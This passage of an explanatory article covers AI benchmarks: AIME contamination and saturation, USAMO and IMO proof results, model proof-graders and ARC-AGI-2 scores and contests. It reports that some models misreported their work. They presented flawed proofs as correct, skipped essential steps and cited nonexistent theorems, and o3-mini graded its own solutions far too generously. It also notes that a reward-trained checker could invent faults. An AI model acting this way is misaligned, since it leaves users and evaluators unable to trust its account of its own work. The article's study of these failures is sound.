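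The eight near-copies make little difference. Even if o3-mini had solved all eight from memory, it would still have solved about 82% of the other 22 problems. GPT-4o could have learned from the same web pages, yet it got only 14 of its 120 attempts right. Even if all 14 were on the near-copies, it would have failed more than half of its 32 attempts at them. Balunović and colleagues note that the near-copies were mostly easy and judge that they didn't affect the overall results.

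The last 13 points are more open to doubt. GPT-5.2's training data runs through August 2025, more than six months after the exam, so it could include the problems and full solutions. The AIME 2026 scores would be a better check, but the leading result has a similar weakness. Dekoninck and colleagues report 97% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, two months after that year's exam.

Models released before the 2026 exam provide some evidence about contamination. GPT-5 nano, released in August 2025, scored 76.7% on AIME 2026, 8 points below its MathArena score on AIME 2025. That gap is about one standard error, so it could be a small contamination effect, a harder exam or chance. The evidence is clearer for the small Qwen3 model from 2025, whose gains from reinforcement learning were as large on AIME 2026 as on the older exams. Dekoninck and colleagues also found that models' results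 on questions from new research papers were almost always very consistent, whether the papers appeared before or after a model's release.

Contamination may therefore have helped turn a score in the nineties into 100%, but models would have come close without it. It is a more serious problem for claims that small models improved on AIME 2024, where the reported gains were often no larger than the excess MathArena found.

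### The end of AIME as a test of leading models

A perfect score also shows that an exam's questions are no longer hard enough. When Vals AI last updated its results, on 16 April 2026, the top twelve models scored between 95.4% and 98.1%, a difference of fewer than two problems out of 60. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models. The results still show some differences in efficiency. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 Mini, scored only a point apart, but Mini used three times as many tokens.

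Dekoninck and colleagues retired AIME 2026 and the other contests from MathArena's active tests the same year because of saturation and concerns about contamination. GPT-5.5 had scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT. The *AIME 2026* page on LLM Reference, a website that collects published scores, lists a top result of 99.2% but doesn't record who ran the test or which harness they used.

Models continued to improve on harder problems after their AIME scores had levelled off. Epoch AI rated contest problems on a single difficulty scale and found that public models solved over 95% of those rated up to 5. GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 and 7, and Epoch AI attributes the remaining gap to a lack of reliability. MathArena built Apex from 12 contest problems that four leading models, including GPT-5, had failed on all four attempts in August 2025. Within a year, the best score on Apex was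 80%. AIME could not have measured that progress, because GPT-5 had already scored 95% on it. But Apex, like AIME, checks only final answers, which can be correct without a valid proof.

Dekoninck and colleagues think AIME is still useful for testing smaller models and comparing new training methods. Researchers still use it for that, sometimes with older exams. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, used the 2025 exam as one of its two mathematics tests, 19 months after students took it.

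## Can models that find right answers also write proofs?

On AIME, a solver can get the right number without a valid argument. Suppose the problem is to count the regions formed in a circle when every pair of five points on its edge is joined by a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same point inside the circle. One, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, so a solver might assume that the number doubles each time and answer 16. That answer is correct, but the doubling rule is wrong, because six points give 31 regions, not 32. A program that only compares 16 with an answer key can't detect the faulty reasoning.

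A proof has to show why the number is correct. Starting from one region, each line adds another, and so does each crossing. Five points give 10 lines and 5 crossings, so there are 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 regions. Six points give 15 lines and 15 crossings, so there are 31. It is hard to automate the checking of arguments like this when they are written in ordinary language, which is why DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training problems.

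### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the stage after AIME, has six problems over two days. Each requires a written proof and is worth 7 points. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to 11 reasoning models, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted every problem four times, with a prompt that asked for all the steps and warned that skipping any would lower the grade.

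The four judges had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each solution independently, using a scheme they had agreed beforehand. They did not know which model had written a solution, except that the team could not fully hide the identities of five models it added later. The table compares some of the results with AIME scores from Balunović and colleagues:

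| Model | AIME 2025 | USAMO problem 1 (of 7) | USAMO problem 4 (of 7) | USAMO total (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | – | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 89.2% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | – | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 70.0% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The other five models scored between 1.2 and 2.0. Nearly all the points came from problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. Spending more didn't help. o1-pro cost $228 to run and scored 1.2 points, while the best model cost 91 cents.

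USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so the need for proofs explains only part of the gap. Problem 5 gives a better idea of how much proofs matter, because its answer is easy to guess. It asks which positive integers k make the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) to C(n, n) divisible by n + 1 for every positive integer n. When n is 2, the sum is 2 + 2^k, which is divisible by 3 only if k is even. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n. In one attempt, the Qwen model QwQ correctly answered that k can be any even number, but it earned no points on the problem in any of its four attempts, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points.

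The judges recorded the first serious error in each failed solution. The most common was faulty logic, which included unjustified steps. o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" and skipped it. Models also tended to try the same wrong approach on every attempt. On problem 2, which concerns a class of polynomials, Google's Flash-Thinking tested a single polynomial and claimed the result held for all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems and papers that don't seem to exist. The models mostly calculated well, although the original R1 got one sum on problem 5 badly wrong and rejected k = 4 because of it.

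Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models' answers were almost always presented as correct. The only notable exceptions were two o3 answers with a statement that it had no rigorous solution. Petrov and colleagues partly blame training that rewards final answers. QwQ, for example, ended its attempt on problem 5 with a boxed 2, the format that such training usually requires. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare models trained in different ways.

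### Gold-medal scores in July 2025

The IMO has the same format as the USAMO, with two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, the publicly available models that Balunović and colleagues tested on its problems all scored below 40%. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased system had scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, which about 8% of contestants win. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in a blog post that both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and missed problem 6.

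IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions by the criteria they used for students, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Google's system worked from the official problem statements within the time limit. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its model's solutions, and they had to agree on each score. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who said the model worked under the same time limit without tools or internet access.

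Outsiders could check the published proofs but not how the systems had produced them. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were correct but did not validate the system behind them. The organisers also couldn't confirm how much computing power the companies used or whether people had helped, as Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports. Even a small hint could matter. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* gives the example of problem 4, where including the number 6 in the prompt would amount to cheating. Google gave its system some general tips for IMO problems and a collection of good solutions to other problems.

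Problem 6 shows how a pattern in small cases can mislead. It asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2,025 rows and columns while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. Leaving the diagonal bare takes 2n − 2 tiles on a grid of side n, which is the minimum for sides of 2 and 3. On a grid of side 4, that arrangement takes 6 tiles, but a two-by-two tile in the middle with four dominoes around it takes only 5. For a grid of side 2,025, the minimum is 2,112, a little over half of the 4,048 that the diagonal arrangement takes.

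### AlphaProof and the formal route

A year earlier, Google DeepMind had avoided having to judge proofs in ordinary language. Its AlphaProof system wrote proofs in the formal language Lean, so a computer could check every step. A language model suggested the next step of a proof, and AlphaProof searched through possible continuations. Google DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. Whenever AlphaProof found a proof that Lean accepted, training made it more likely to suggest those steps. During the contest, it also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

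At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points, which was silver-medal level and one point short of gold. But experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days.

The formal approach doesn't reward persuasive but faulty arguments. It does require translating each problem into formal language, and a correct proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't solve the original. The 2025 systems needed no translation and finished in hours, but their developers needed another way to tell good proofs from bad ones during training.

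### Training on work that is hard to check

OpenAI and Google revealed little about how they solved this. Luong and Lockhart mention parallel thinking and new reinforcement learning techniques that used theorem-proving data. OpenAI said its model used general-purpose methods and was not built for the IMO.

DeepSeek published a full method in November 2025 with its model DeepSeekMath-V2. The company first trained a proof checker. Human experts scored model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound with minor gaps, or 0 if they were fatally flawed. The checker listed each proof's faults and then scored it, and it received more reward the closer its score was to the experts'.

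With that reward alone, a checker could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. DeepSeek trained a second checker to judge whether the faults were real, and made its verdict part of the first checker's reward. It then trained a model to write proofs, with the first checker's score as the main reward. The model also had to assess its own proof and was rewarded for accuracy, so it received a higher reward for admitting a gap than for hiding it. As the proofs improved, they became harder to check, so DeepSeek ran the checkers many times on each difficult proof and used the combined verdicts instead of human marks as new training data.

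DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench* collects results on olympiad-style proof problems. On the advanced part, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 61.9%, and an attempt to reproduce the result got 57.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 35.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 30.0%. These figures come from different papers, which may have graded the proofs differently, but the gap is large. At the end of 2025, GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, could solve every AIME 2025 problem but still failed most of the hard proofs. By March 2026, the top score was 91.9%, from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly writes, checks and revises its proofs.

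### The 2026 olympiads

At the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai, AI systems got full marks for the first time. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company known in English as RedNote, developed it as the lightest of three related models. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score for its Celia system. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

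Companies received the problems after the students had finished, and they had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that it sent its solutions to the IMO organisers for grading.

Deedy Das, a technology investor, informally tested systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math and reported a perfect 42 points for all four, though AFP does not report who marked them. Cheap models had also become good enough for gold. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test of eight models by Cline, a coding assistant company. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 30 points for 12 cents, about 1/140 of what Claude Fable 5 cost. The gold cutoff was 29, so a small marking difference could have changed the medal. Still, no public model in MathArena's tests had reached 17 points a year earlier.

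### How well models grade proofs

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so both training and testing increasingly rely on models as graders. Petrov and colleagues tried this in 2025 with three models, giving each the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded answer. These are some of the total scores out of 42:

| Solutions written by | Human judges | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
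|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

When o3-mini graded its own solutions, it gave them almost 22 times as many points as the human judges did. It also ranked QwQ above every other model, so subtracting a fixed amount from every mark would not have corrected the ranking. o4-mini was much closer to the judges overall, but its marks were too high by an average of 8.5 points for the four OpenAI models and 2.8 for the other seven. The difference may reflect style as much as favouritism, because the judges found OpenAI's solutions unusually clear, and a wrong proof can be more convincing when it is clearly written.

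Under MathArena's method for the 2026 USAMO, two strong models act as judges, using marking schemes written by human experts, and the lower of their two scores counts. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists 36 out of 42 for MiniMax M3, the only model on its page. Taking the lower score helps when one judge is too generous, but not when both miss the same error.

Newer models still grade less reliably than experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and planted errors, each designed to lose particular points. They then compared the marks that models and experts gave to 48 of these solutions. Their main measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times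 as much as a one-point difference.

Two experts' marks had a kappa of 0.76 and matched exactly 58% of the time. When given a reference solution and marking scheme, every model had a kappa below 0.70 with the human marks. Some models were consistently generous. Kimi K2.5 gave about two points too many out of 7, even when using the majority vote of 16 gradings. DeepSeek V4 Flash was slightly too strict. The planted errors were meant to be subtle, so these models might do better on proofs with more obvious errors. The study also did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

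Arguing for different marks can help a model grade proofs. In MABGrader, the model writes a case for each mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair those cases are, rating the most promising ones more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from about 0.45 to 0.63, but DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.66, the same as with an ordinary majority vote.

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the best model's kappa was only 0.53, because a grader has to work out for itself what a correct proof would need. MABGrader compares each case with a reference solution, so it can't be used without one. A mathematician with a new theorem usually has no such solution, though contest organisers can supply one.

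## What does ARC-AGI-2 test, and how did scores rise?

Every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle has one correct answer, a grid of coloured squares. A program can check a solver's grid against it square by square, which avoids the difficulty of grading proofs. The answer is also much harder to guess than an AIME answer, because with ten possible colours, even a three-by-three grid can be filled in a billion ways.

### One puzzle, worked through

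A puzzle has at least two example pairs, typically three, and one or more test inputs. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 squares. The solver gets two attempts to produce the whole output grid for each test input (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*), and an answer with even one wrong square earns no credit.

Here is a miniature puzzle in the same format. R is a red square, B is a blue one, a dot is an empty one, and a slash marks the end of a row:

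| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · / · · B / · · · | · · B / · · · / R · · |
| Example 2 | · · · / · · R / B · · | B · · / · · · / · · R |
| Test | · R · / B · · / · · R | ? |

In both examples, red squares fall to the bottom of their column and blue squares rise to the top, so the test output is B · · / · · · / · R R. The first example alone also fits other rules. Every row could move up one place, with the top row going to the bottom, or squares in the left column could fall while squares in the right column rise. The second example rules out both, because its bottom row moves to the top and the square in its left column rises.

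A solver who can't decide between two rules can use one attempt on each. Since a task counts as solved if either answer is correct, a score on this test is a kind of pass@2. But a system may produce and discard hundreds of other answers before submitting its two.

### What the puzzles are meant to measure

AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of the test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Most benchmarks measured skills a system already had, which developers could improve by adding training data. Chollet wanted to measure "skill acquisition efficiency", or how well a system learns new tasks (quoted in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*). Each puzzle therefore has its own rule, so that nobody can prepare for it in advance. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object,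 simple counting and basic spatial relations, which children usually have before age four.

AI systems scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the ARC-AGI tests. Later progress exposed some weaknesses in the test's design. Most of the puzzles took only one or two steps of reasoning, so a program could solve many of them by brute force, trying combinations of basic operations until one reproduced the examples. With 100 operations, such as "rotate the grid" or "keep the largest object", there are only 10,000 two-step combinations to try, compared with 100 million four-step ones.

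ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder in several ways:

- Puzzles take more steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before.
- The same rule can apply differently depending on its context.
- Some shapes act as symbols, so the solver has to work out what they stand for.
- Wrong answers can look very similar to the right one.

The miniature puzzle could become harder in the same ways. For example, a green square in one corner might mean that red rises and blue falls, and the colour that ends up lowest might determine the colour of a border around the grid. A solver would have to work out what the green square means, then move the squares, and only then draw the border.

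### How well people do

ARC Prize tested more than 400 people, none of them experts, on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. The common statement that humans score 100% therefore means that a small group of people can solve every puzzle between them, not that a typical person can.

The average person scored 60%. Vahdati and colleagues also report that about 75% of the people who attempted a given puzzle solved it. The second figure may be higher because it leaves out the puzzles that ARC Prize rejected as too hard. The 100% figure resembles a model's pass@N, except that the attempts come from different people. If each person has a 75% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of three people solves it is 98%.

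The comparison between AI and humans depends heavily on which human score is used. In December 2025, the best models scored about 46 points below a group of people but only six below the average person. Two months later, the best models had passed the average person.

The older test, ARC-AGI-1, was easier for people, too. Two people who attempted its private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved all of them. In a New York University study, the average worker on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles.

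### Public and hidden puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 has public puzzles for training and practice, including 400 training puzzles from the first version. Its semi-private and private sets contain 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize ranks contest entries on the semi-private set while the contest is running, then uses the private set for the final results. Contest programs run without internet access, so nobody outside ARC Prize and the contest platform, Kaggle, needs to receive those puzzles.

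On a set of 120 puzzles, each puzzle is worth 0.8 percentage points, and a score of about 50% has a standard error of 4.6 points. Small differences between models near that level are therefore weak evidence that one is better. ARC Prize's public leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, or about $83 per puzzle for 120 puzzles.

### The o3 preview and the 390-fold fall in cost

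OpenAI's o3-preview, which scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, far exceeded that limit, at about $4,500 per puzzle in its high-compute setting. A year later, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on the same test at roughly 1/390 of the cost.

That comparison is accurate but easy to misread, because Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the fall in cost to using fewer parallel attempts. If o3-preview's cost fell in proportion to its computation, its high- and low-compute settings compare with GPT-5.2 Pro as follows:

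| System | Attempts per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, high compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
| o3-preview, low compute | 6 | 75.7% | about $26 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | not published | 90.5% | $11.64 |

Most of the 390-fold drop in cost came from making fewer attempts, not from OpenAI making the same amount of computation cheaper. A single o3-preview attempt cost about $4.40, so cutting the number of attempts from 1,024 to six reduced the cost by a factor of about 170, to $26. The rest of the drop, from $26 to $11.64, is only a factor of 2.2.

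The improvement is still real, because o3-preview's score fell by almost 12 points without the extra attempts. GPT-5.2 Pro beat o3-preview's best score for less than the price of three o3-preview attempts. The fairest comparison is probably with o3-preview's low-compute setting. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher at less than half the cost.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-2

When ARC-AGI-2 came out, models that were doing well on ARC-AGI-1 scored close to zero. Most of the rise came between November 2025 and April 2026:

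| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March 2025 | near 0% | – |
| o3 | mid-2025 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 17.6% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | 45.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 52.9% | – |
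| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 68.8% | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, later version | February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 95.8% | – |

The most striking rise was from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* notes that the two models came out four weeks apart, yet the newer one solved about 42 more of the 120 puzzles. That difference is too large to be explained by chance. By contrast, GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking is one or two puzzles, and Thinking ran at the highest effort setting while Pro ran one level below.

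OpenAI didn't explain what had changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By then, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were all quoting ARC-AGI scores when they released models, so they had a strong incentive to do well on the test. According to The Decoder, the companies were tuning their systems for it. There is also some evidence that the models were familiar with the format, so part of the rise in scores may not reflect better general reasoning.

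Cost rose and then fell. Expensive methods set the records of late 2025 and early 2026, and GPT-5.5 then matched them far more cheaply.

### Refinement loops

For a few days in December 2025, a small company called Poetiq held the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2. It had built a refinement loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score from 31% to 54% without retraining it.

Refinement loops suit these puzzles because every puzzle comes with its own test. A rule that doesn't turn the example inputs into the example outputs must be wrong, and a program can check this without knowing the answer to the test input. A typical loop works like this:

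1. The model studies the examples and proposes a rule, often as a short computer program.
2. The software runs the program on each example input and compares the result with the correct output.
3. If any square differs, the software shows the model where the program went wrong.
4. The model revises the program or tries a different idea, and the software tests it again.
5. Once a program reproduces every example, the software runs it on the test input and submits the result.

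On the miniature puzzle, a model might first propose a program that moves every row up one place. The program would pass the first example but fail the second, where it would put the blue square in the middle row instead of the top one. The model could then look for a rule that doesn't move every row in the same direction.

A rule that fits every example can still give the wrong answer. With only the first example, the loop would have accepted the row rule and submitted the wrong grid. The two attempts help because a system that finds two rules that fit every example can submit the answer from each.

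A reasoning model can do something similar within its chain of thought by proposing a rule, checking it against the examples and starting again. An outside loop makes the check more reliable because a computer runs the program exactly, while a model tracing a rule through a large grid in its chain of thought can easily get a square wrong. According to ARC Prize, adding outside loops did not meaningfully improve reliability until the models of late 2025, such as Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

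Poetiq's loop raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 with Gemini 3 Pro alone to about $31, a factor of 38. On 120 puzzles, it solved about 28 more and cost about $3,600 extra, or about $130 per additional puzzle solved. Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Claude Opus 4.5, at around $60 per puzzle.

Poetiq's lead ended later the same month, when GPT-5.2 Pro matched its 54% score without an outside loop. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 85% for about a sixteenth of what Poetiq's system had cost. ARC Prize had expected companies to build general improvements like Poetiq's loop into their own systems, which may explain the later scores. Better models may instead have needed fewer corrections, and the published scores aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

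Other researchers varied what the loop refines. In the 2025 contest's paper track, Jeremy Berman's system evolved rules written in plain English, keeping and revising the more promising ones. Eric Pang's system did the same with Python programs and built a library of useful pieces to reuse on later puzzles. SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, also fine-tuned the language model on its own search attempts, much as STaR had trained a model on its own solutions. SOAR reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

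### The 2025 contest

ARC Prize also holds a public contest on Kaggle. Entries run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the large commercial models. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, MindsAI came third with 12.64%, and the fourth-place team scored 6.67%.

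NVARC relied on test-time training, which had also produced the top score in 2024. Ordinary models keep the same parameters while they answer questions, but with test-time training, the system briefly trains the model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. Three examples are very little to learn from, so teams make variants of the puzzle by changing all its grids in the same way. Rotations and reflections alone turn one puzzle into eight, and swapping colours produces many more. ARC Prize counts test-time training as a refinement loop as well, in which the system revises the model's parameters instead of a written program.

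NVARC trained its model on large amounts of synthetic data, in this case computer-generated puzzles. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. This doesn't fit well with Chollet's aim, because his definition of efficient learning takes into account how much experience a system has had. A system that needs so much practice to solve a quarter of the puzzles is cheap to run, but it isn't an efficient learner by that definition.

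NVARC's 24% on the private set and Gemini 3 Pro's 31% on the semi-private set aren't quite comparable, though they look close for systems of such different sizes. The costs aren't quite comparable either, since NVARC's reflects the hardware the contest provided and Gemini's is the price Google charged its customers.

### Very small networks

The contest's first prize for papers went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has almost 100,000 times as many. The tiny model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly above o3's mid-2025 score on ARC-AGI-2.

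The network is not a language model and writes no chain of thought. It keeps two things in memory, its current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In each round, it updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the existing notes, and then uses the notes to improve the answer. It can do this for up to 16 rounds. Because the same small network runs repeatedly, it can carry out a long series of dependent steps without many layers, and later rounds can correct earlier mistakes. A chain of thought gives a language model the same advantage, except that its intermediate results are in words.

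CompressARC, which won third prize, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters and no training before the test. For each puzzle, it starts with a random network and trains it on that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. A rule such as "red falls and blue rises" is shorter than a list of every square in every output, so a network that finds a compact description has often found the rule. CompressARC scored at least 20% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

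In 2026, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* described AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. It searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. AlexNot solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the two must have solved partly different puzzles.

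These small systems show that some of the puzzles can be solved without a huge network or knowledge of language. But they are specialized, and the Tiny Recursive Model, which can only fill in the kind of grid it was built for, cannot write software or answer questions about history as Gemini 3 Pro can. None of the small systems scored close to the large models on ARC-AGI-2. The largest gain for a small network came in 2026, when a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

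### The grand prize

The 2025 contest offered a grand prize of $700,000 to the first team to score 85% on the private set within Kaggle's limits. Entrants also had to publish their code before they saw their final score. The top score was 24%. ARC Prize judged at the time that engineering had become the main obstacle to 85% accuracy, but that reaching it efficiently would take new scientific ideas.

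Vahdati and colleagues were more sceptical in early 2026. They pointed out that commercial models reached about 85% only at a cost of $7 to $14 per puzzle, while the best contest entries scored 16–24%, and suggested that money was making up for a lack of general reasoning. That was a reasonable reading at the time, but GPT-5.5 brought the commercial price below $2 per puzzle in April, and the contest entries caught up in November.

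ARC Prize announced that 2026 would be the last year for ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle. An early version of its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* said the grand prize would therefore go to the top score whether or not it reached 85%. Four teams passed 85% on the private set, according to the results ARC Prize published on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25% and won what EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the first ARC-AGI grand prize. The final rules set the grand prize at $275,000 and added a $150,000 bonus, which the four teams shared.

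A year later, one of the top-ranked entries scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the system, which uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 176 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing its own programs. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

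The difficulty was running such a large model on four modest graphics processors within twelve hours, or about three minutes per puzzle if a run covers all 240 hidden ones. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks and stored the rest at three bits per parameter instead of the usual 16. Further training helped the smaller version imitate the original. One of the submissions also used reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of many such choices, which largely supports ARC Prize's view that accuracy had become an engineering problem. But the approach depends on a language model far more capable than any that contestants could download in 2025, and the contest's $0.20 per puzzle doesn't include the cost of training that model.

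## Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar problems?

Keeping a test's problems secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the problems may still closely resemble public ones. A model can then raise its score by learning the style of the test, and the improvement may not carry over to anything else. Researchers have checked for this by looking for signs of familiarity in models' reasoning, making larger versions of well-known puzzles, rewording known problems and inventing games that come without instructions.

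### Gemini and the ARC colours

ARC Prize sends each puzzle to a model as rows of digits, one per square. The prompt doesn't mention ARC or explain that the digits stand for colours. Yet when ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits. Matching ARC's ten colours to digits at random would get both right only once in 90 tries. Gemini had almost certainly learned the numbering from ARC material in its training data.

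This isn't evidence that Google trained the model on hidden puzzles, because a model could learn the colours from any of ARC's public practice puzzles. Learning that 3 means green also doesn't reveal which rule a new puzzle follows.

ARC Prize worries that the public and hidden puzzles are so similar that a model trained on enough public ARC data could do unusually well on the hidden ones without having been trained on them. It believes this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but doesn't know whether companies are doing it deliberately or how much it raises scores. The colour names show only that Gemini had learned the format. A tester could measure the effect on its score by presenting the same puzzles in an unfamiliar form, such as with letters in place of digits, and seeing how far the score fell.

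NVARC won the 2025 contest with only 24% despite training on a huge stock of artificial puzzles, so training alone clearly wasn't enough. ARC Prize also regards the models' progress as real, because reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from their training data than earlier models could, if their training covered the general subject.

### Apple's larger puzzles

A model that has learned a general method should be able to use it on a larger version of the same problem. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

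The standard method is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target, and then move the others on top of it. Moving the smaller stack works the same way, with one fewer disk each time. A tower of n disks needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

The other puzzles were:

- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
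- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. The main pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens and no tools. A simulator checked every move, and any illegal move made the solution wrong.

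On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models led on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, even though they had plenty left. Including the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference.

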